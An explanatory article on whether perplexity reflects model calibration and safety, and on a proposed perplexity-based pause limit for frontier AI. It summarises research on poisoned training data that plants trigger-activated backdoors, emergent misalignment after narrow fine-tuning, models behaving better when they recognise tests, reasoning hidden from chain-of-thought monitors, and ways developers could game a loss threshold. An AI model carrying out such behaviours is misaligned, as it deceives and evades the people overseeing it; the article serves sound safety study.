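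A worse Brier score than random guessing doesn't mean the five models were less useful than guessing. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21, which is also worse than the random guesser's. The guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and reports low confidence. Scoring the probability assigned to the correct option avoids this problem. The guesser's log loss is 1.39, while the other model's is 0.94 if it spreads its remaining 30% evenly over the other three options. This isn't possible when a model states only its confidence in its chosen answer, so accuracy has to be reported next to the Brier score.

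System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often discuss hallucination instead of calibration. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. The model could have improved by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often. Neither change would show whether the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was more informative about calibration because it gave the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after post-training.

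### Selective answering

In selective answering, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, or a program passes the question to a person or a more expensive model. Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding a doubtful answer is often better than giving it with a warning, because some people ignore warnings.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers risk. The table applies three thresholds to the earlier example with 100 questions, in which the model stated 60%, 80% or 95% confidence. The last column gives 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

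| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Right answers | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 69 | 31% | −24 |
| 80% | 50% | 39 | 22% | 6 |
| 95% | 20% | 18 | 10% | 12 |

Researchers can compare two models by their risk at the same coverage, or by their average risk over all coverage levels. Comparing risk without accounting for coverage would favour a model that answered only the easiest questions.

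If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is positive when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Based on its stated confidence, it would answer the questions it rated at 80% and 95%, and score 6. But it is overconfident, and its answers at 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time. After recalibration, it would answer only the questions it had rated at 95%, and score 12.

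Recalibration improved the decision here without improving the ranking of the answers. Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration improves the trade-off between risk and coverage, but temperature scaling can't do this for yes-or-no questions because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The risk at each level of coverage stays the same, and only the confidence threshold needed to reach that coverage changes. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the order of confidence between questions, so the trade-off may get better or worse.

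Calibration alone cannot separate Model B's right answers from its wrong ones, because the model gives every answer the same confidence. With a threshold of 95%, it answers every question before temperature scaling and none afterwards, and no other threshold would separate the 10% of answers that are wrong from the rest. Separating them would require a lower refinement term or, in terms of ranking, a higher AUROC.

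Selective answering also needs a suitable scoring system. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, does not penalize wrong solutions, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues find in most benchmarks.

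## Does lower perplexity mean safer behaviour?

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence can still behave harmfully. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two scam emails is more likely to fool an elderly person, and it answers that the first has a 70% chance of working. It should have refused, however well calibrated such answers are. Safety depends on whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth, treats people fairly and stays within the limits people set for it, and log loss contains no term for any of these.

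### Learning from human text

Much of what people write is false, abusive or careless. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the internet content that models learn to imitate. Log loss rewards this imitation, as in the earlier example of false claims about vaccines. If 5% of the replies on a forum are abusive, a model that gave abusive replies a total probability of 0.1% would behave better than one that gave them 5%, but its expected loss would be about 0.15 nats higher per reply.

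*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of them, on health, law, politics and other subjects. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This could be because a model that predicts its training text better is also better at reproducing the misconceptions in it.

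Early results like these led to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the rules. Entrants submitted a set of text-completion examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models. The organisers offered up to $250,000 in prizes.

Larger models reversed many of the trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined 11 of the contest's tasks and found that on six of them, scores fell as models grew and then recovered as they grew further. With one worked example in the prompt, all the downward trends became U-shaped or flat. The pattern has not disappeared entirely, since *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

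Later training also matters. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity and truthfulness in the Llama 2 base models and in the Tülu 2 models, which are instruction-tuned versions of them.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.47 | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.88 | 33.8% | 32.3% |
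| Tülu 2, 7 billion | 6.00 | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Tülu 2, 13 billion | 5.34 | 58.1% | 56.8% |

The larger base model had lower perplexity but gave slightly fewer truthful answers, partly because the smaller one gave uninformative answers more often. Instruction tuning raised perplexity and made both models much more truthful. Of the two tuned models, the one with lower perplexity was more truthful.

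*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.14 and a safety score of 50.3. The chat version had a worse perplexity, 7.23, but a better safety score, 62.6.

### Rare behaviour in a large average

Suppose a change in a model affects one held-out token in 100,000 and costs 10 nats each time, which means that the model gives the right token about 1/22,000 of its earlier probability. The average loss rises by

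$$\frac{10}{100{,}000}=0.0001\text{ nats}$$

and perplexity rises by 0.01%. The standard deviation between small training runs that differ only in their random seed is 27 to 110 times as large, at 0.0027 to 0.011 nats. To change the average by 0.01 nats, roughly the smallest difference between two runs that we could treat as real with Sengupta's noise figure, the behaviour would have to affect one token in 1,000.

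With enough held-out text, a developer could measure a difference of 0.0001 nats in loss between two particular models, but could not tell from that number whether the cause was dangerous behaviour or slightly worse punctuation.

Even when the held-out text is relevant to safety, a large difference in behaviour can have little effect on perplexity. Suppose a held-out set consists entirely of dangerous requests followed by 100-token refusals, and the first token of each reply decides whether the model refuses. One model has a 0.01% chance of complying and another has a 1% chance. Their losses on the first token are 0.0001 and 0.0101 nats. Averaged over the whole refusal, that difference is only 0.0001 nats per token, although the second model is 100 times as likely to comply.

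Many dangerous situations don't appear in held-out text at all, so a model's behaviour in them has no effect on its perplexity.

### Compressed models

Compressed models are also a good test of whether perplexity tracks safety. Xu and colleagues pruned or quantized four models in 35 ways each and measured the compressed models' perplexity, toxic language, bias and truthfulness. Quantization mostly preserved the overall bias and toxicity scores, while pruning changed the models much more at the same compression rate.

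The overall scores did not show changes for particular groups. Storing Llama-2-13B with 8 bits per parameter raised its perplexity only from 4.88 to 4.92, but its bias score for age, which rises when the model gives the stereotyped answer more often, went up by 9.4 points. One of the age questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride with an app and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. For questions that combine race and gender, the score fell by 1.2 points.

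A safety score without perplexity can be just as misleading. When Xu and colleagues removed 60% of Llama-2-13B's parameters by the simplest pruning method, the share of toxic output on one test fell from 9.4% to 3.3%. But perplexity rose from 4.88 to 11.84, and the drop in toxicity was probably not real, because toxicity detectors often rate broken English as harmless.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with the originals or the most precise versions available. In ten of these versions, text quality improved or fell only slightly, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose main quality score had gone up. Kadadekar judged quality by coherence and similarity to reference texts and did not measure it by perplexity,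 so the results are only indirect evidence about perplexity.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured loss and refusal in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Loss was measured by how well each quantized model predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.038 nats per token, or about 4% in perplexity. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the original complied 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit version 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error, the loss hardly changed, but compliance still fell by 5.8 percentage points.

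In Qwen2.5-3B, quantization had the opposite effect. This table shows the results of a test that makes it harder for the model to refuse.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Rise in loss, nats per token | Change in harmful replies, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| 4-bit, finer rounding | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| Standard 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 0.265 | −0.7 |

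The version with the largest rise in loss showed no significant change in behaviour. To find out why, Kaya added random errors to the parameters, matching the size of the real rounding errors. On average, these had almost no effect on refusal, so the effect of rounding depended on the particular pattern of errors. Two models with the same loss can differ in which replies became more likely.

Quantizing the three models to 8 bits changed the loss by up to 0.002 nats, 20 times the effect of the rare behaviour in the earlier calculation, but did not significantly change refusal. Even 4-bit quantization does not have to change refusal much. The Q4_K_M format caused no significant change in the two models Kaya tested with it, and Kadadekar found changes of less than 3 points with the same format.

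### Poisoned documents

In a backdoor attack, someone plants documents in the training data so that a model misbehaves when it sees a certain trigger and acts normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 such documents. The trigger was meant to make the models write nonsense.

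The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to measure how nonsensical the models' own output became after the trigger. Those figures do not measure the attack's effect on held-out perplexity, which was probably tiny. Held-out text without the trigger never activates the backdoor. If the held-out text is a random sample of the same poisoned collection, the backdoor slightly improves the score, because the model has learned to predict nonsense after the trigger. Even if this lowered the loss by 10 nats on every poisoned token, the average loss would fall by only 0.00002 nats.

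The team also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. On standard benchmarks, the model did about as well as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

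### Narrow fine-tuning

A small amount of further training can also change behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers said artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

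The team's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

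These figures describe behaviour, not how held-out perplexity changed. Later work looked at the loss on the fine-tuning examples. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, adds that the general solution consistently had the lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find alternatives, but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A developer who picked the fine-tuned model with the lowest loss on such examples might therefore get the more broadly misaligned one.

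It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and in reasoning models. It also cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training on purely narrow data is unrealistic and say researchers should mix in harmless examples.

### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can try to improve a model's behaviour by changing the text it learns to predict or how they present that text. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining. The best was conditional training, in which another model scores the training text by how well it fits human preferences, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. The language model still learns what bad text looks like, but it associates that text with a low score, so users can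 ask for text with a high score.

Conditional training preserved the model's performance on other tasks. It also satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, where the model first learns undesirable behaviour and is then trained to avoid it.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary text for one model and text with most discussion of AI filtered out for another. For the other two, they added synthetic articles and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

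The team then gave the models two sets of questions. Each question described a situation and had the model choose between two actions, one of which was harmful and would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
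|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The advantage remained after instruction tuning and preference training, which were identical for all four models. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

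Tice and colleagues checked general ability with seven benchmarks rather than perplexity. Adding good examples lowered the average score by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the team added them. When they were added throughout pretraining, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while the score for following instructions stayed at 62%. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

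Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world, and the models tested were far less capable than the best models. The method didn't prevent the broad misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning, either. Still, all four models learned by minimising log loss, and changing about 1% of the text cut harmful choices by more than three-quarters. We can't tell from a perplexity score alone which of these texts a model trained on.

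### When better prediction helps

Better prediction can make a model safer. A model must learn something about what people consider acceptable in order to predict how a moderator will respond to an insult or what a nurse will tell a worried patient. It must also recognise an address, and what counts as sharing it, to follow an instruction such as "don't share my address". A model that predicts text badly may cause harm because it misinterprets its input.

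*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely related to ability, including those for truthfulness and for resisting fixed sets of adversarial inputs. Scores for bias and calibration were only weakly related to it. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning that they told people what they wanted to hear, and to pose a greater risk of helping someone make weapons. The greater weapons risk is unsurprising, since a model that has learned more chemistry can give more useful help to someone making a poison.

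Perplexity can be a reasonable guide to safety among similar models. Wee and colleagues quantized the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and among the four existing methods that left the model usable, lower perplexity always went with a higher safety score. Their own method, which aims to keep the model's predictions close to those of the chat version and away from those of the base model, was an exception. Its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the best existing method (8.41 compared with 8.29), but its safety score was higher (60.1 compared with 57.5).

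Perplexity can measure one kind of unfairness directly. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.4 on tweets in African American English and 19.0 on tweets in English associated with white speakers, a difference that an average over all the tweets would have hidden. The tweets may also have differed in subject and length, but a gap this large suggests that the model would serve some people less well.

### Questions that need direct tests

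Developers can use perplexity to notice that training has failed or that compression has badly damaged a model. They need to test behaviour directly to answer questions such as these:

- Does the model refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones, without refusing harmless requests that look similar?
- Does it tell the truth when many people believe something false, or when the user wants a different answer?
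- Does it treat groups of people differently?
- Does it deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown when it has a reason to?
- Has fine-tuning or compression changed its behaviour on tasks that the developer did not mean to affect?

Safety tests have to use the version of the model that people will use, with its normal instructions and any tools it can operate. They also need many examples. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

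Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts makes a real change easier to see, but individual answers are unreliable evidence. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit quantization changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of replies in the test that makes refusal harder, although the overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed. The measured rate also depended on the judge, as another language model rated 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies in that test as harmful, while the estimate from human labels was 38%.

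Behavioural tests can also miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger. Developers therefore need to control who can add to their training data and to search it for suspicious documents, since neither perplexity nor ordinary testing is likely to reveal a backdoor after training.

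## Could a perplexity threshold serve as a safety limit?

Developers could use perplexity as a signal to stop and check a model, even though it cannot show that the model behaves well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and argued that a limit based on loss alone could stop weaker models while letting stronger ones through.

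### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The business news site PYMNTS pointed out that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

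The argument starts from OpenAI's own history. The log-perplexities below were measured on its internal code, and the perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open mathematics problems |
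| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

From GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open problems, perplexity fell by only about 20%.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code because the code has never been public, so models can't have memorised it from the web. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI staff joking that a model is its loss on that code.

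Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful once models solve them. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely solved the tests that people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the loss kept falling. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an earlier warning.

The main worry is that AI will speed up research on pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began only after it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up.

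The idea of a threshold has some independent support. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value. Models with equal loss also had equal scores, whatever their size. But all the models in each comparison had the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, which is not true of models from different companies, or even of one company's models over four years.

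The thresholds in the table are also much easier to see in hindsight. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, asks how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since many other things were improving at the same time. OpenAI's series doesn't show how much. It gives a reason to expect something new near 0.70, but no way to tell whether it will be dangerous.

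Pachocki admits four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different evaluation text and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining, especially from chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

Pachocki expects that as loss nears its floor, smaller drops will bring larger gains in ability. If so, each step between evenly spaced loss limits, such as 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, could allow a larger gain than the one before.

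### How fast is the loss falling?

Two days after OpenAI's figures came out, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots log-perplexity against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity went from falling by roughly 2% a year to roughly 14%. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest, unreleased model.

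GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model in the series, has a log-perplexity of 0.761. A released model would reach a limit of 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate, or almost three years at the slower one. The unreleased model is already at 0.732, nearly halfway to that limit.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. The faster line covers only about nine months, which is too short a period to show whether the new pace will last.

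The acceleration may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user objects that METR left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI caught up quickly after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

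Anthropic's figures provide some support for this explanation. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and Anthropic's best unreleased model in November (0.225), it fell by 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. That is well short of a sevenfold acceleration, even though ending the comparison with an unreleased model makes the recent pace look faster.

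The two companies measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Another puzzle is that improvement in measured ability did not speed up as much as improvement in loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason that METR researchers offered on December 5. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity scores one token at a time, while many benchmarks let a model reason at length, so a model could improve greatly on perplexity and less on those benchmarks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly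 than its usual reports.

### Ability gains at unchanged loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and thanks Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's data. Kaplan's first objection is one that Pachocki had already conceded: the loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds evidence of how much this matters, using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. These are the figures in 机器之心's report:

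| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

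Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI scores grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat during much of that period. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

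According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. A safety limit would require an upper bound, because developers would have to know that no model with a loss above the limit could reach a dangerous level of ability.

Pachocki could reply that a base model limits what later training can achieve. That may be true, but neither company's figures show how much reinforcement learning can improve a given base model before the gains stop.

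Still, loss and ability moved together much more closely in Anthropic's 2026 models, again using the figures that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

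Apart from the August model, a lower loss always went with a higher score, as we would expect when one company trains a series of models in similar ways. But the gain in score for a given drop in loss varied a lot. A drop of 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came with a gain of 4.7 points, while a drop of 0.011 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came with about the same gain. So even within one company, nobody could reliably convert a loss limit into a level of ability.

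### Making the loss look worse

A limit would also change developers' incentives. They currently try to get the loss as low as possible. If they had to pause when it fell below a threshold, they would benefit from a higher measured loss, as long as the finished product was just as good.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise a model's held-out perplexity to avoid the limit. 机器之心 lists several ways to do it. A developer could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model on next-token log loss. It could also let the format of its training text drift away from that of the evaluation text. Each choice could have an ordinary technical justification, so none requires dishonesty. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer would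 lose little by letting it rise. To lower a capability score, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

Experiments by Yano and colleagues suggest that Kaplan is right about the learning rate, since leaving out decay raised the loss by up to 0.127 nats without making the fine-tuned models worse. Losses on different text aren't strictly comparable, but this increase is nearly as large as the 0.15 gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematics-solving model.

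A careful agreement could close some of these loopholes. For example, auditors could copy the model, decay its learning rate in a standard way, and then measure the loss. This test would be much harder to apply to a model that never produces ordinary next-token probabilities.

### Would a limit lead to riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is that developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could use it to train smaller base models much more intensively, or even move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

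机器之心 reports that Anthropic trains its models with reinforcement learning in thousands of environments, each with tasks and a way of rewarding success. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than do what people wanted. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

Kaplan compares four Claude models post-trained at about the same time to argue that stronger pretraining may be safer. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Scores improved with the size of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan attributes this to more capable base models generalising better from alignment training.

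Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also covers only four models from one company, and it varies the base model, while the objection is about what happens when developers do more reinforcement learning. A direct test would train the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each version. A model with a lower score isn't necessarily less dangerous, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

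However, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Kaplan accepts this concern about monitoring but, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, says developers can strengthen separate monitoring models at the same pace and use them to catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

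OpenAI has evidence that better pretraining can hide a model's reasoning, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning can give a model bad aims. A limit on loss would reduce the first risk and might increase the second. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two.

### Can different companies use the same limit?

Perplexity can be compared directly between companies under favourable conditions. Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's evaluation set, and its MAI-2 Base model has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on that set. This is close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

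Suleyman calls this a special case. Other companies use different tokenizers, so they would probably need to report bits per byte. They would also need other evaluation text, because OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with every competitor, and sharing it would make it harder to keep out of training data. A neutral organisation could hold a private collection and run the tests itself. It would still have to choose the mixture of text, and a collection with a lot of program code would favour companies that train mainly on code.

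Even OpenAI's series may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures aren't adjusted for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

Random sampling error from a small held-out set probably can't explain the recent fall on its own. This error shrinks with the square root of the amount of text, so the estimate by Ajroldi and colleagues for their much larger set implies an error of about 0.017 nats with 1 million tokens. That is much less than the drop of more than 0.1 in OpenAI's loss since early 2026, and testing every model on the same text makes the comparison more precise. A systematic problem is harder to rule out. For example, if newer training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely,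 the loss on that code would fall faster than the loss on other text, however large the set was.

Small errors would matter more near a limit. An error of 0.01 corresponds to about three weeks of progress at METR's faster rate, compared with more than five months at the earlier rate.

### A warning or evidence of safety?

In Pachocki's plan, crossing a perplexity limit would be a warning that new abilities may be close. OpenAI's history and the close match between loss and ability in Anthropic's 2026 models give some support for this use. But staying on the permitted side of the limit would not be evidence of safety, as the gains from GPT-4o to o3 show, and a low loss would not in itself be evidence of danger.

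Safety would depend on developers reaching the milestone, and perplexity can't show whether they have. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches the company uses, none of which is perplexity. OpenAI gives its models fixed tests for known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users. It also studies how they behave in real use and has AI agents try to provoke misconduct. These methods have weaknesses too, partly because models can recognise a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

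Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but would not make it the only limit. The reports by 机器之心 and Faisal describe the other measures:

- a general capability score, such as the ECI, taken after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a record of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.

This is closer to Pachocki's position than the public disagreement suggests, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers could use both kinds of measure. Suppose they had agreed to pause if the loss fell below 0.89 or the capability score rose above 140. The first condition would have applied to GPT-4.5, the second to o1 and o3, and neither to GPT-4o. Developers would also have known the loss before reinforcement learning, when they could still decide not to go ahead with it.

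Both measures are probably better than the one in current laws. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art, because training methods have become much more efficient. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Loss does reflect more efficient pretraining, which is an advantage of Pachocki's proposal.

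Any of these limits would need outside checks, because the models most likely to speed up AI research are often unavailable to the public. Anthropic's November model, for instance, scored 6.9 points above its best released model. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after a new frontier model finishes training, during which the company would test the model but not use it to develop more capable AI.
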